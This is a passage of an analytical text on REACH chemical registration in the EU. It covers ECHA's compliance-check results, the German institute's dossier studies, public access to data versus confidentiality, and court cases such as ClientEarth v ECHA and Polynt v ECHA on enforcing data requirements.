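Faults in a dossier usually come to light only when ECHA checks it for compliance. In the first ten years, ECHA found most of the dossiers it checked non-compliant, at rates that ranged from 61% in 2013 to 91% in 2016. Researchers at a German federal institute reviewed thousands of dossiers using their own method and found 24% of the data entries non-compliant in one tonnage band. That figure is a share of data entries rather than dossiers, so it isn't directly comparable with ECHA's rates, although people often quote them side by side.

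### How ECHA examines a dossier

Article 41 of REACH allows ECHA to check any registration. ECHA staff can examine whether the required data are there, whether the reasons for omitting standard studies are valid, and whether the chemical safety report is adequate. They can also examine whether a company that opted out of submitting data jointly had an objective reason.

ECHA's *Evaluation under REACH Progress Report 2013* (2014) describes two kinds of check. In a full check, which ECHA calls "overall", assessors examine a dossier in stages. They start with the substance's identity, because they can't judge whether a rat study is relevant to a chemical they can't identify. If the identity is clear, they move on to the hazard data, and once those comply, to the chemical safety report. A dossier with several faults can therefore receive more than one decision. ECHA picks some dossiers for full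 checks at random and others because it sees a possible problem, such as heavy use of read-across for the most demanding studies.

In a targeted check, assessors look only at particular parts of a dossier. Software searches the whole database for dossiers that are likely to be deficient on the most important endpoints, mainly cancer, genetic damage, reproductive harm, and persistence and build-up in the environment. ECHA also targets substances that a member state is about to evaluate in depth. It also targets companies that file outside a joint submission and rely on many adaptations even though the joint dossier has reliable data. By the end of 2013, it had issued 24 decisions against such companies. In 17 cases the company then joined the joint submission, and in the other seven it improved its own dossier.

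Passing a targeted check is weak evidence about the rest of the dossier. If assessors looked only at the genetic damage section of the floor polish ingredient's dossier, they would miss the weak read-across used in place of a 90-day study.

When ECHA finds a fault, it must send the company a draft decision within 12 months of starting the check. The company has 30 days to comment, and if it adds the missing information, ECHA can close the case. Otherwise the draft goes to the member states. If they propose changes, their committee must agree unanimously, or the Commission decides. Of the 280 draft decisions resolved in 2013, 121 ended because the company updated its dossier, and 159 became final decisions. ECHA's statistics generally count a dossier as non-compliant if the check led to a draft decision, so they include faults that the company soon corrected.

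### The 5% minimum

The original law required ECHA to check at least 5% of the dossiers it received in each tonnage band. The recitals mention only "a percentage" and give no reason for choosing 5%. According to ECHA, the minimum is meant to instil confidence in REACH by ensuring that the checks cover a definite part of the database. The minimum was also what remained of the White Paper's more ambitious plan for evaluation by authorities.

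ECHA's checks covered a larger share of substances than of registrations, because all the registrants of a substance share its hazard data. By the end of 2013 ECHA had checked 1,130 of the 19,772 registrations from the 2010 deadline (5.7%), which covered 957 of about 2,700 substances (35%). But most of the checks were targeted, so for many of those 957 substances ECHA had looked at only part of the data.

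Coverage was also very uneven. Of the 1,130 checks, 1,063 were on dossiers in the top tonnage band, 58 on dossiers at 100–1,000 tonnes, six at 10–100 tonnes (1.2% of registrations in that band) and three at 1–10 tonnes (0.4%). The law set no date for reaching 5%, and ECHA's own target for the end of 2013 applied only to dossiers above 100 tonnes.

### ECHA's results

The earlier figures in the table come from ECHA and *Target met for 5% compliance checks of the 2010 registration dossiers*. The 2015 figures come from HBW Insight (2017), a news service for the consumer products industry, and the 2016 figures come from *Evaluation under REACH*, ECHA's progress report on that year.

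| Checks | Number | Non-compliant | Type and selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dossiers from the 2010 deadline, checked by the end of 2013 | 1,130 | 69% | About 30% full and 70% targeted |
| All checks from 2009 to 2013 | 1,348 | 66% | Full and targeted |
| Random picks among these | 175 | 70% | Full |
| Checks concluded in 2013 | 928 | 61% | Full and targeted |
| Checks concluded in 2015 | 183 | 82% | First year of a new ECHA strategy |
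| Checks concluded in 2016 | 184 | 91% | Mainly substances above 100 tonnes with a potential concern |

Dossiers picked at random failed more often than those chosen on suspicion, at 70% compared with 65%. This is probably because assessors read the random dossiers in full but examined most of the suspicious ones only in part, so they found fewer of the faults in them. The software also raised many false alarms. In 2013 ECHA closed 273 targeted checks on the most important endpoints without taking any action.

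ECHA had changed how it selected dossiers to check, so the rise to 91% can't show that their quality declined, although HBW Insight reported that compliance in 2016 was "down from 2015". Food Packaging Forum's *Toxicological data missing in REACH registration dossiers* notes that the 2016 checks focused on high-volume substances that might endanger health or the environment. A better search for faulty dossiers raises the failure rate even if the average dossier stays the same or improves.

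The kinds of fault also changed. Many of the early ones concerned basic description. In the 159 final decisions of 2013, ECHA asked for physical and chemical properties 61 times and for details of the substance's identity or composition 43 times, but for a 90-day study and a prenatal study in a first species only 20 times each. By the end of 2017, ECHA had checked 1,952 registrations and made 2,586 requests for information, according to CHEManager's *ECHA Publishes Progress Report 2017*. The most common gaps were now in data on harm to the unborn, genetic damage, reproduction and long-term effects on aquatic life. Studies of these effects are expensive, and the effects are hard to notice without them.

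The Commission's second review of REACH, published in March 2018, concluded that the law was effective overall but listed non-compliant dossiers among the most urgent problems. The review relied heavily on ECHA's own findings, so it gives them more political weight than independent confirmation.

### How the German studies worked

Germany's environment agency commissioned the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment to survey the dossiers systematically, because ECHA's checks were not designed to measure the quality of all of them. The institute also looked for substances that urgently needed regulation. The survey appeared in three parts.

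The first part of *REACH Compliance* (Springer, Herrmann and colleagues, 2015) examined dossiers for existing chemicals at 1,000 tonnes or more that companies had registered by the 2010 deadline. It included only lead registrants and companies that had submitted their own data, which gave 1,932 dossiers as they stood in March 2014. The researchers excluded 118, nearly all because companies had registered the substances as a group, and screened the remaining 1,814. This set covered almost all the dossiers of this type, and the researchers had not selected any on suspicion.

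They examined eight subjects in each dossier: genetic damage, repeated dosing, reproduction (including effects on the unborn), breakdown by living organisms, breakdown by other means, build-up in living tissue, toxicity to aquatic life, and exposure of the environment. For each subject they followed a decision tree, a fixed series of questions based on the REACH annexes, which led to one of four results:

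- "Compliant" meant that the entry met the requirements, usually with an accepted standard study or a clear legal exemption.
- "Non-compliant" meant that it did not, for example because the study had used a different substance and the company had not explained why.
- "Complex" meant that the researchers could not decide without a closer analysis, typically because the company relied on an adaptation.
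- "Testing proposal" meant that the company had offered to do a study.

Each dossier then received a single verdict. One non-compliant entry made the dossier non-compliant, and a dossier was compliant only if every entry was. By this rule, 58% of the dossiers were non-compliant, 42% were complex, and one was compliant. Most of the non-compliant dossiers failed on only one or two subjects. Most of the complex ones had five or six undecided entries, so the screening had not shown whether they complied.

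The result of one compliant dossier in 1,814 is easy to misuse because it mainly reflects how often companies use adaptations, which the first part did not assess. A dossier with a flawless read-across argument for one endpoint and perfect standard studies for all the others would still have been classed as "complex".

The second part of *REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Maul and colleagues, 2017), published in 2018, checked whether the adaptations in the same 1,814 dossiers met the formal conditions in the annexes. A read-across, for instance, needed a reliable study on the other substance and a documented reason for the similarity, but nobody judged whether the reason was scientifically convincing. The share of non-compliant entries now ranged from 12% to 61% depending on the endpoint, as did the share still undecided.

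The second part also checked, in a random sample of dossiers, whether the material used in the main studies matched the registered substance. It excluded studies that the company had declared as read-across. The two matched in 66% of the studies and differed in 28%, and in 6% it was impossible to tell. Some of the mismatches were probably read-across that the company had failed to label.

### The 2020 results for 100–1,000 tonnes

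For the third part, Oertel, Menz and colleagues (*REACH Compliance*, 2020) screened 2,053 lead and individual dossiers submitted by March 2017 for existing chemicals at 100–1,000 tonnes. They then assessed the adaptations in a random sample of 500. They separated effects on the unborn from other reproductive effects, which again gave eight endpoints, and reported on environmental exposure separately.

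For repeated-dose toxicity, for example, the researchers first looked for a rodent study of 90 days or longer, and found one in 15% of the 2,053 dossiers. Another 9% had a testing proposal, and 9% had neither a study nor a reason for its absence. The other 67% remained undecided, nearly all because the company had used an adaptation.

The researchers then read these adaptations in the sample of 500. Companies often argued that a 90-day study was unnecessary because a 28-day study had shown no toxicity. Under the annexes, this argument is valid only if the company also shows, among other things, that the body does not absorb the substance and that people have limited exposure to it. Of 35 attempts to use the exceptions for this endpoint, 21 failed because the company had not addressed all the conditions. Overall, 45% of the entries were compliant, 12% had a testing proposal, 26% were non-compliant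 and 17% were still undecided.

The next table shows the final results of all three parts. The figures for the second part are averages that the third part gives for comparison, and the undecided share is the remainder.

| Part | What the researchers counted | Compliant | Non-compliant | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, 1,000 tonnes or more | 1,814 dossiers, without assessing adaptations | One dossier | 58% | 42% |
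| 2018, 1,000 tonnes or more | Endpoint entries in the same dossiers | 34% | 33% | About 33% |
| 2020, 100–1,000 tonnes | Endpoint entries in 500 dossiers | 45% | 24% | 31% |

The rates behind the averages in the last row differ widely. Data on aquatic toxicity were non-compliant in 46% of the dossiers, and data on genetic damage in 32%. Reproductive toxicity had the lowest rate, 9%, but only because 76% of its entries stayed undecided. This band requires the extended reproductive study only when certain results trigger it, and the researchers did not have time to check every dossier for those results.

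Dossiers in the lower tonnage band seem better, but much of the difference may come from other causes. Companies at 100–1,000 tonnes have to provide one prenatal study instead of two. Their dossiers were also three years more recent, and ECHA had published its framework for assessing read-across in the meantime. The researchers had also become more lenient when a study had used a different substance, because they now searched the dossier for a read-across justification before failing the entry.

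### Dossiers, substances and endpoints

ECHA's 91% and the German 24% can both be correct, because the first is a share of dossiers and the second is a share of endpoint entries. A dossier contains many entries and fails if any one of them fails.

Suppose a dossier has ten endpoints, each with an independent 90% chance of being compliant. The chance that all ten are compliant is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so about 65% of dossiers would be non-compliant even though only 10% of the entries were. With twenty endpoints, only about 12% of dossiers would be fully compliant. High-volume chemicals require more endpoints, so their dossiers are less likely to be fully compliant even if companies take the same care over each study.

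Real faults are not independent, because a careless registrant is likely to make several mistakes in the same dossier and a careful one none. If all the faults were in the same tenth of the dossiers, 90% of dossiers would be fully compliant, but if every dossier had exactly one fault, none would be. Both cases are consistent with a 90% rate for entries, so nobody can convert a rate for entries into a rate for dossiers without knowing how the faults are distributed.

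The real figures show this effect. Springer and colleagues found that 28% of the entries on genetic damage and between 3% and 15% of those on each other subject were non-compliant, but 58% of the dossiers were. In 2016, according to ECHA, its staff evaluated more than 1,200 of the more demanding endpoints and asked for information on 550 of them. At most 46% of these entries therefore failed, while 91% of the dossiers did. Each dossier had about six or seven such endpoints, so if faults had occurred independently at that rate, only about 2% of dossiers would have had none. The actual share was 9%, which suggests that faults do cluster within dossiers.

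Substances are a third possible unit of counting. If a lead registrant with twenty co-registrants submits a weak prenatal study, one substance has a gap, but 21 registrations depend on that study. If one company opts out and submits poor data while the joint dossier is sound, one registration is deficient, but regulators still have good data on the substance.

The German researchers and ECHA applied different standards. In the 2020 study, 61% of the read-across entries passed the formal check. A far smaller share passed ECHA's own checks, where assessors also judge the science and mostly look at dossiers they doubt. Springer and colleagues compared their results with ECHA's for 31 substances and found that the two largely agreed, after allowing for updates and for adaptations the study had not assessed. This is reassuring about the method, although the sample is small.

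### Objections from industry and the replies

Chemical companies can object that failing a whole dossier for one bad entry is too harsh. Springer and colleagues accepted that their rule was conservative and that, with so much information required, some was likely to be inadequate. They argued in its defence that the annexes set only the standard requirements for chemicals at this volume, that some of these chemicals reach several hundred thousand tonnes a year, and that the subjects they chose were particularly important for health and the environment. Their defence is reasonable if the aim is to count the dossiers that need work, but the rates for single endpoints are a better measure of how much data is missing.

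A second objection is that a "non-compliant" entry often has a poor justification rather than missing data. The German researchers agreed with this too. Oertel and colleagues stressed in 2020 that a non-compliant entry was not necessarily a true data gap, since the company might be able to correct it with a better justification and no new test. This bears on CEFIC's complaint that regulators explain too little when they reject alternatives to animal tests. If companies don't know what a good justification looks like, some of the failures result from poor guidance. The German researchers also saw possible ambiguities in the annexes and in ECHA's guidance.

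Environmental groups can reply that justifying an adaptation is the company's job, and that an authority deciding on a restriction can't use an argument nobody wrote down. They can also point out that the German method was lenient. It counted a testing proposal as compliant, although a proposal contains no result, and it passed formally complete adaptations without judging the science. Some of the 45% would probably fail a full check by ECHA.

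Some of these points suggest that 24% understates the true share of missing data, and others suggest that it overstates it. The figure is the share of entries that failed a mostly formal examination, and it would have been 55% if all the undecided entries had failed as well.

The first two parts used dossiers from March 2014 for most of their results, and the third used dossiers from March 2017, so companies can also object that the results are out of date. The faults are unlikely to have disappeared quickly, though, because most companies were slow to update their dossiers unless ECHA wrote to them.

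### What the rates imply for all registrations

There is fairly strong evidence that most dossiers in the top tonnage band had at least one deficiency around 2014. The German screening covered nearly every lead and individual dossier for existing chemicals in that band and found at least 58% non-compliant by its rules. ECHA's random checks support this, since nearly all of them must have been on high-volume substances given how few others it examined. With 175 checks, the 70% figure has a sampling error of about seven percentage points in either direction. ECHA warned against treating its results as representative of the whole database, but two very different methods agree, so biased selection is unlikely to explain the finding.

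In the 100–1,000 tonne band, 46% of dossiers had a deficient entry for aquatic toxicity. The share with a deficient entry for at least one endpoint must be higher, since some dossiers that passed on aquatic toxicity will have failed on another endpoint. If faults were independent across endpoints, that share would be about 90%.

There is hardly any evidence on compliance below 100 tonnes. ECHA concluded 20 checks on such dossiers in 2013, ten of which led to a draft decision, and the German studies excluded these tonnage bands. Yet more than half of the dossiers submitted for the three registration deadlines were for the last one, which covered existing chemicals at 1–100 tonnes. The data therefore do not support claims that most REACH registrations are non-compliant. Low-volume dossiers have fewer endpoints and so fewer chances to fail, but their registrants were often less experienced,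 and it is unclear which matters more.

### Missing data and dangerous chemicals

A failed check does not show that a chemical is dangerous. The dossier may describe the composition unclearly, or lack a fish study for a substance that is harmless to fish. A known carcinogen may also have a compliant dossier.

A missing study is not evidence of safety either, since most of the new substances tested under the old law were dangerous in some respect. How serious a gap is depends on the endpoint and on how people use the chemical. If the floor polish ingredient has no valid 90-day study, nobody can say with confidence how much of it a cleaner can safely breathe in over the years. The chemical safety report will still give a figure, but it will be based on a guess about the missing result.

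The statistics don't show why data are missing. A company that expects a bad result has a reason to put off the study, and if that explains the gaps, the untested chemicals would be more dangerous than average. But a company may also omit a study because it has good grounds to expect no effect and wants to save money and spare animals.

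## What the public can see and what companies may keep confidential

ECHA has examined only some dossiers closely, so researchers, environmental groups and competitors could in principle find many of the faults it misses. According to the recitals of REACH, citizens should have free and easy access to basic data on the chemicals they may be exposed to. In practice, outsiders can read the results of most studies but rarely the full reports. Academics who examined the public database in 2015 often could not find out why a company had omitted a study.

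### What Articles 118 and 119 cover

In Articles 118 and 119 of REACH, the European Parliament and Council set different rules for different parts of a dossier.

| Status | Information |
|---|---|
| Always public | Names of most hazardous substances; classification and labelling; physical and chemical properties; behaviour in the environment; the result of each study on harm to people or wildlife; exposure levels at which the company expects no harm; guidance on safe use |
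| Public unless ECHA accepts a request for confidentiality | Study summaries; the total tonnage band of the substance; trade names; dangerous impurities that affect its classification; other contents of the safety data sheet; chemical names of some new substances (for six years) and of some intermediates |
| Normally confidential | Exact tonnage; precise use; full composition of a mixture; links between a manufacturer or importer and its customers |

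A company that wants to keep a study summary or a trade name off the internet has to pay a fee and explain in its dossier how publication could harm its own or someone else's commercial interests. ECHA decides whether the reason is valid. Anyone can use the EU's general law on access to documents to request information that ECHA holds but does not publish. ECHA then has 15 working days to answer, and can take another 15 in exceptional cases. It may release even an exact tonnage or a mixture's recipe if urgent action is essential to protect health, safety or the environment.

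Outsiders have had little way to judge how strictly ECHA assesses these requests. Ingre-Khans, Ågerstrand and colleagues (2016), in *Transparency of chemical risk assessment data under REACH*, noted that the database showed which information ECHA had agreed to withhold. But ECHA did not publish the company's justification or its own decision, although it published other kinds of decisions.

### Results, summaries and full reports

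After a 90-day study, the laboratory writes a full report on its methods and findings, but the company generally submits only a summary to ECHA. Under REACH, a "robust study summary" must be detailed enough for a reader to assess the study independently, with little need for the full report. An ordinary "study summary" only needs enough detail to show whether the study is relevant.

ECHA must always publish the result of a study, but a company can ask it to withhold the summary. REACH doesn't define "result", so ECHA had to decide what counted as one. The part of the dossier format that describes studies had more than 6,200 fields. After consulting industry and environmental groups, ECHA classed 2,502 of them as results and 1,738 as parts of a summary, and decided that the other 1,966 fell outside Article 119. It usually treated a numerical value as a result and a detailed description of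 the method as part of a summary. ECHA explained how it had classified the fields to the EU's ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies and closed the case without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, 2013).

If the summary is public, a toxicologist can see which species the laboratory used, what doses it gave and what it found, and can notice if the study was too short or used too few doses. To tell whether the company's summary is accurate, the toxicologist would have to compare it with the full report. If the laboratory had recorded slight liver damage in several rats and the company had dismissed it as irrelevant, the summary might not mention it. Ingre-Khans and colleagues point out that outsiders can't verify that companies have reported all the relevant information from unpublished reports, because companies only have to summarise their studies.

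### What academics could find in the database

Ingre-Khans and colleagues tested how far an outsider could follow companies' reasoning. They copied the repeated-dose toxicity data for 60 substances from ECHA's website, as it stood on 1 September 2015, into their own database. They picked 51 of the substances at random from a list supplied by the German institute that surveyed the dossiers, with equal numbers from three categories of data availability. The other nine were well-studied chemicals already subject to authorisation or restriction. The sample therefore does not represent all registrations, and the researchers did not check whether the data were correct.

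The researchers could not identify 328 of the 523 sources cited in the dossiers (63%) because the author, title or publication details were missing. Most of these 328 were companies' own reports. ECHA withheld the details to protect personal data and commercial interests.

The researchers could identify at least one source for 76% of the study summaries on the softener DEHP, which independent scientists had studied extensively. For the other 59 substances, they could do so for 31% of the summaries, and for only 20% of those covering the "key" studies on which companies mainly relied. Outside checking is therefore hardest for chemicals where a company's own studies are almost the only evidence.

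Reasons for omitting a study were even harder to find. Companies had reported 62 omissions for 37 of the substances. The website gave a broad category for each one, most often "other justification" (35 cases), but included the company's argument for only two. If the company behind the floor polish ingredient had omitted its 90-day study because people are barely exposed, a reader would have seen "exposure considerations" but no estimate of exposure.

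ECHA's software left out these explanations because they might contain confidential information, even when the company had not asked for confidentiality. This part of the dossier would have been especially useful to the public, because ECHA and the German researchers found many adaptations inadequate.

Ingre-Khans and colleagues also tried to trace how companies had calculated safe exposure levels. A company typically starts with a dose that caused no harm in animals and divides it by an "assessment factor" to allow for uncertainty, such as differences between rats and people. If rats tolerated 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day and the factor is 100, the safe level is 1 milligram. A reader who sees only the final figure can't tell whether the factor was large enough. Of 297 safe levels, 74% came with an overall factor, but only 24% came with a breakdown and justification of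 that factor, and 22% came with the value of the starting dose.

Not all of this was due to confidentiality. Companies had filled in some dossiers much more thoroughly than others, and three of the 60 substances had no published conclusions about hazard, although the law required them. Public access also revealed that three substances had two toxicological summaries each, sometimes with different conclusions for the same type of exposure. A label on one of them, which the website did not explain, meant that a company had opted out of the joint dossier.

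### Requesting a chemical safety report

The chemical safety report, required at 10 tonnes a year or more, contains more of the company's reasoning, but people have to request it. In September 2014 the researchers asked for the reports on nine substances. They withdrew the request after ECHA said it could not process so many long documents in time, and then asked for the reports on five. Several registrants had written their own reports, so ECHA found 28 for these five substances, averaging 100 pages each. The researchers agreed to accept only the lead registrants' reports and received them after 57 working days.

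The five reports explained most of the omitted studies, but ECHA had blacked out author names for unpublished studies in all five, details of the substance's composition in four, and the discussion of some study results in one. In two, it had also removed exact tonnages and figures that would let a reader calculate them, such as the estimated concentration of the substance in the environment. Keeping tonnages secret can therefore prevent outsiders from checking a company's risk estimate.

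### ClientEarth v ECHA

Two environmental groups had already taken ECHA to court over tonnages and registrants' names. In December 2010 the International Chemical Secretariat (ChemSec), based in Sweden, asked ECHA who made or imported each of 356 substances and in what exact quantity or, failing that, in which total tonnage band. ChemSec considered 311 of the substances carcinogenic, mutagenic or toxic to reproduction, 17 persistent in the environment and likely to build up in living tissue, and the other 28 of equivalent concern. ECHA refused, and ClientEarth, a group of environmental lawyers, joined ChemSec in challenging the refusal.

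In September 2015, the General Court, the EU's lower court, gave the groups a partial victory in *ClientEarth v European Chemicals Agency (ECHA)* (Case T-245/11), ruling in their favour on the names of registrants. ECHA had argued that naming registrants could reveal their links with customers, which Article 118 normally protects. The Court replied that the names appear in the safety data sheet, and that Article 119 requires ECHA to publish the sheet's contents unless it accepts a confidentiality request. This more specific duty took precedence over the general presumption in favour of secrecy.

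By then ECHA had published most of the names. The Commission's lawyers had advised in December 2010 that ECHA was obliged to publish them, and ECHA changed its policy on 3 May 2011, three days before the groups filed their case. It began publishing names in November 2012. By April 2014 the website named 6,611 companies that had registered the substances in question, though the lists were incomplete or missing for 55 substances. Only 95 registrants had asked ECHA to keep their identity secret, which suggests that most did not consider publication of their names a serious threat.

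The groups lost on exact tonnages. They argued that the public should know how much of a dangerous chemical is on the market so that people can press for safer alternatives. The Court found this argument too general to outweigh the presumption that disclosure harms companies. ECHA had said that exact figures would reveal market shares to competitors, and it did not have to prove harm to each company.

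The groups also relied on an EU rule that normally gives the public access to information on emissions into the environment, even if disclosure harms a company. The Court held that making or selling a chemical is not in itself an emission, because an emission must be an actual release, not just a possible one.

The Court also did not order ECHA to provide total tonnage bands, because ECHA had not yet calculated them when it refused the request. ECHA has published them since June 2012, but they do not show which data each company must submit. A total of 100–1,000 tonnes could come from one company that must submit a 90-day study or from many small importers that do not have to, so an outsider who knows only the total can't tell whether a missing study breaks the law.

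### The case for keeping studies private

Companies pay for the studies, and a competitor that could copy them would have an unfair advantage. The company that complained to the Ombudsman had registered early, in January 2010, and feared that publication would let companies with later deadlines benefit from its work at almost no cost. ECHA answered that rivals could not just copy published data into a dossier, because registrants must have the full study report or permission to refer to it. The Ombudsman agreed that REACH's rules on sharing data and costs appeared to address the concern. When the company updated its dossier in April 2011, after the first registration deadline, it did not ask ECHA to withhold the study summaries.

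Those rules do not bind a rival outside the EU that needs hazard data for its own government. The law of the rival's country determines whether it can rely on a published European study, so a company could finance a foreign competitor's market access without compensation. The main world trade agreement on intellectual property has a specific rule for test data submitted for marketing approval of medicines and agricultural chemicals. Data on industrial chemicals gets only the agreement's general protection for trade secrets, which is of little use once a study is public.

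The danger that a competitor will use a study someone else paid for is greatest when full reports are published, since a foreign authority may not accept a summary as sufficient evidence. It is much smaller when a company publishes its reasons for omitting a test or its choice of assessment factor, because a competitor might copy the argument but would not gain a study.

Researchers and environmental groups can reply that other scientists can't test a study they have never seen. This matters more under REACH than in most research because the company that pays for a study profits if the study finds no harm. Ingre-Khans and colleagues cite evidence that conflicts of interest can bias risk assessments, intentionally or not, though they do not claim that companies generally distort their data. As a compromise, independent researchers could be allowed to read full reports under a duty of confidentiality.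 They could then check the summaries without giving competitors the data, although they might not be able to publish everything they found.

### ECHA CHEM and the laws of 2025

ECHA has made the public data easier to search and compare, but Articles 118 and 119 still determine what companies may keep confidential. In June 2016 it introduced simplified substance profiles and began to publish more of the summaries that link a safe exposure level to the study behind it, initially for new and updated dossiers. It launched a new public database, ECHA CHEM, in 2024 and moved its inventory of classifications there in May 2025. The inventory now covers 360,000 substances, according to CIRS Group.

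The EU has also decided to combine chemical data from different laws. Lawmakers formally adopted the three acts of the "one substance, one assessment" package on 13 November 2025, according to a note on the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). One act creates a common data platform on chemicals. Under the draft reproduced by EU Monitor, the platform was to include monitoring data, safety limits and a database of study notifications, with access for authorities and the public.

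Study notifications could make it harder for companies to leave an unwelcome study out of the dossier, because they would have to declare it before knowing the result. Publishing summaries can't solve this problem. The platform is less likely to provide access to full study reports under REACH, because ECHA usually receives only summaries.

### How well publication has worked as a check

Publication seems to have been a weak check on quality so far. Most of the evidence of faulty dossiers comes from ECHA and the German institute, not from the public. ECHA was already publishing registration data when the institute found most of the top-band dossiers from 2014 non-compliant. Some companies may have taken more care because others could read their work, but there is no comparable set of unpublished dossiers to measure this against.

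Competitors can sometimes challenge a dossier more effectively than the public can. Ingre-Khans and colleagues describe a case in which a registrant appealed against ECHA's acceptance of another company's dossier, which lacked basic physical, chemical and toxicological data. The Board of Appeal found that ECHA's automated completeness check did not fulfil the agency's duty to verify that dossiers were complete. ECHA then announced the manual step. The registrant had a commercial reason to pursue the case and the right to appeal. An academic who finds a gap in a dossier can publish it or report it to ECHA, but then depends on ECHA to act.

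## Why a deficient registration usually stays valid

When ECHA finds that a dossier lacks a required study, it sends the company a decision setting out what it must supply and by when. The company keeps its registration and can continue making and selling the substance in the meantime. If it misses the deadline, ECHA refers the case to the authorities of the company's member state, which decide on any penalty. ECHA cannot withdraw the registration as a punishment.

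### From the draft decision to the testing deadline

ECHA's *How to act in dossier evaluation* (2022) describes the procedure. ECHA sends its draft decision to every registrant that has to supply the missing data, including those that only bought a letter of access to the joint dossier. The registrants have 30 days to comment. ECHA generally takes three to nine months to consider the comments, then sends the draft to the member states, which have 30 days to propose changes. If none does, ECHA adopts the decision, so a simple case takes about five to eleven months from draft to final decision. If a member state proposes a change, the registrants can comment again and the member states' committee has 60 days to agree.

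The final decision sets a calendar date by which the company must submit the data. ECHA allows time to hire a laboratory, run the tests, analyse the results and update the dossier. It rarely grants more time, and only if the company shows while the decision is still a draft, with documents from the laboratory, that the study can't be ready by the deadline.

Any registrant that receives the decision can appeal to the Board of Appeal within three months. An appeal suspends the demands the company contests but not the others. If the Board upholds ECHA's decision, it sets a new deadline, so even an unsuccessful appeal gives the company more time.

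A company can avoid the demand if it stops making or importing the substance when it receives the draft decision. ECHA then invalidates its registration and asks for nothing more. Once the decision is final, stopping production or moving to a lower tonnage band no longer releases it from the demand. The decision does not cover companies that register the substance after the draft has gone out. They need the same data for their tonnage band, but ECHA has not ordered them to supply it.

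### One case from 2014 to 2024

Polynt, the Italian manufacturer that used read-across instead of a 90-day study, went through nearly every stage of this procedure. The dates in the table come from two judgments, the EU General Court's *Polynt v ECHA* (2024) and *Polynt SpA v European Chemicals Agency* (2024).

| Stage | Time allowed or usual | Polynt's case |
|---|---|---|
| Submission and completeness check | Up to three weeks, longer around the old deadlines | 15 to 19 December 2014 |
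| Compliance check and draft decision | Up to 12 months | 30 November to 20 December 2016 |
| Comments, member states' review and final decision | About 5 to 11 months in a simple case | Final decision on 18 December 2017 |
| Testing deadline | Depends on the studies | 3 January 2019 for the 90-day study, 25 June 2021 for four others |
| Follow-up evaluation | Starts when the deadline has passed | Decision on the 90-day study on 30 June 2020; notice to Italy about the other four on 4 February 2022 |
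| Appeal to the Board of Appeal | Company must file within three months | 28 September 2020 to 9 November 2021, dismissed |
| Action in the General Court | No fixed length | January 2022 to 11 September 2024, dismissed |

ECHA accepted the dossier as complete in four days, but almost two years passed before it began to check the content. The final judgments came seven years and nine months after the check began. Few cases last this long, because most companies don't go to court.

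Polynt stopped making the substance in May 2019 and argued that this ended its duty to supply data. Under REACH, authorities may request "no further information" once a company has stopped. The General Court held that this rule covers only new requests, not studies that a final decision had already required. Otherwise, it reasoned, a company could ignore a decision, keep manufacturing as long as it liked, and then escape its duty by stopping. This would harm public health and competitors that had paid for their data. The substance was still in circulation, since another company had also registered it.

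Polynt also argued that it could no longer obtain the exact alcohol it had used, so any test would be on a different substance. The court did not accept that a sample from the other registrant would have been useless.

### Follow-up evaluation under Article 42

Article 42 of REACH requires ECHA to examine whatever a company submits in response to a decision. Under its internal procedure, ECHA's *Dossier Evaluation* (2023), this has three possible outcomes:

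- If the data meet the requirement, ECHA closes the case and informs the member states and the Commission.
- If the company has submitted relevant information that still falls short, ECHA can draft a new decision, which goes through comments and member-state review again.
- If the company has submitted nothing, or nothing relevant, ECHA sends the member state a notice that the company has failed to respond.

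A case reaches enforcers sooner when the company's response is irrelevant than when it is weak. ECHA took almost 18 months from the deadline to draft, consult on and adopt a decision rejecting Polynt's revised read-across for the 90-day study. For the other four studies, Polynt offered an adaptation that ECHA considered "manifestly unreasonable", and the notice reached Italy just over seven months after the deadline. A company that wants to delay enforcement can therefore gain more time by submitting a poor argument that needs a proper assessment than by submitting none.

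Some inadequate responses come from companies that tried to comply. ECHA's *Decision taken under Article 42(1) of the REACH Regulation* (2020) concerns an organic peroxide. In October 2016, after examining a testing proposal, ECHA had told the registrant to study the peroxide's effects on unborn rabbits, apparently within a year. The company began a study with corn oil as the carrier, but ended it because rabbits died in every group, including the one that received no peroxide. It then tried a carrier with less oil and ran a full study with a top dose of 200 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. The company found no harm to the mothers or the foetuses.

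ECHA rejected the study because the dose was too low. The standard method aims for some toxicity at the highest dose, so that a negative result is informative. In a pilot study, even 250 milligrams had produced only slight effects. An earlier study in rats had also found foetuses without eyes in the treated groups but not in the untreated group. The company replied that the dosing instructions were vague and that the rabbits had shown clear signs of intolerance at 250 milligrams.

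On 1 June 2020, three years and eight months after the original decision, ECHA concluded that the dossier still did not comply and that the company had to provide a new study. Nobody yet knew whether the peroxide harmed unborn rabbits. But the dispute was about experimental design, and withdrawing the registration in 2017 would have punished a company that was still trying to produce the data.

### Esso Raffinage and who judges a response

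ECHA used to handle unsatisfactory responses more informally. It assessed them itself and sent the member state a letter called a "statement of non-compliance". After ECHA sent one to the French Ministry of Ecology about the oil company Esso Raffinage, the company took ECHA to court.

In May 2018, the General Court annulled the letter. The court allowed Esso to challenge it because it had binding effects, regardless of its form (ClientEarth, *CJEU decides that letter from ECHA to the French government*, 2018). The court also held that ECHA should have followed the Article 51 procedure, in which the member states review a draft (Mullier and Bonavita, *The End of the "SONC" Saga*, 2021).

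Germany appealed, raising the question of whether national enforcers could intervene in the follow-up to an evaluation (Keller and Heckman, *Herb Estreicher in January 28 Chemical Watch Article*). The EU Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in Case C-471/18 P (*Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 21 January 2021*, 2021). It held that ECHA must check whether the information a company submits at ECHA's request complies with the law, and that ECHA has the power to take an appropriate decision on it. Walder Wyss' *European Court of Justice, Decision C-471/18 P of 21 January 2021* (2021) connects this to the last-resort rule on animal testing. A company that receives a demand for an animal study may still answer with an adaptation, and someone has to judge whether the adaptation is good enough.

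The ruling prevents authorities in different countries from reaching different conclusions about the same read-across, a real risk when a joint dossier has registrants in several countries. It also gives companies a chance to comment and appeal. But it makes the process slower, because an inadequate but relevant response leads to another formal decision. Under the ruling, ECHA decides whether the data are adequate, but penalties are left to the national authorities, which must rely on ECHA's assessment.

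### Why ECHA cannot revoke the registration

Article 5 of REACH bars the manufacture and sale of a substance unless a company has registered it "in accordance with" the registration rules, which include the data requirements in the annexes. On a strict reading, a company whose dossier lacks a valid 90-day study has not met this condition, so every tonne it sells is illegal.

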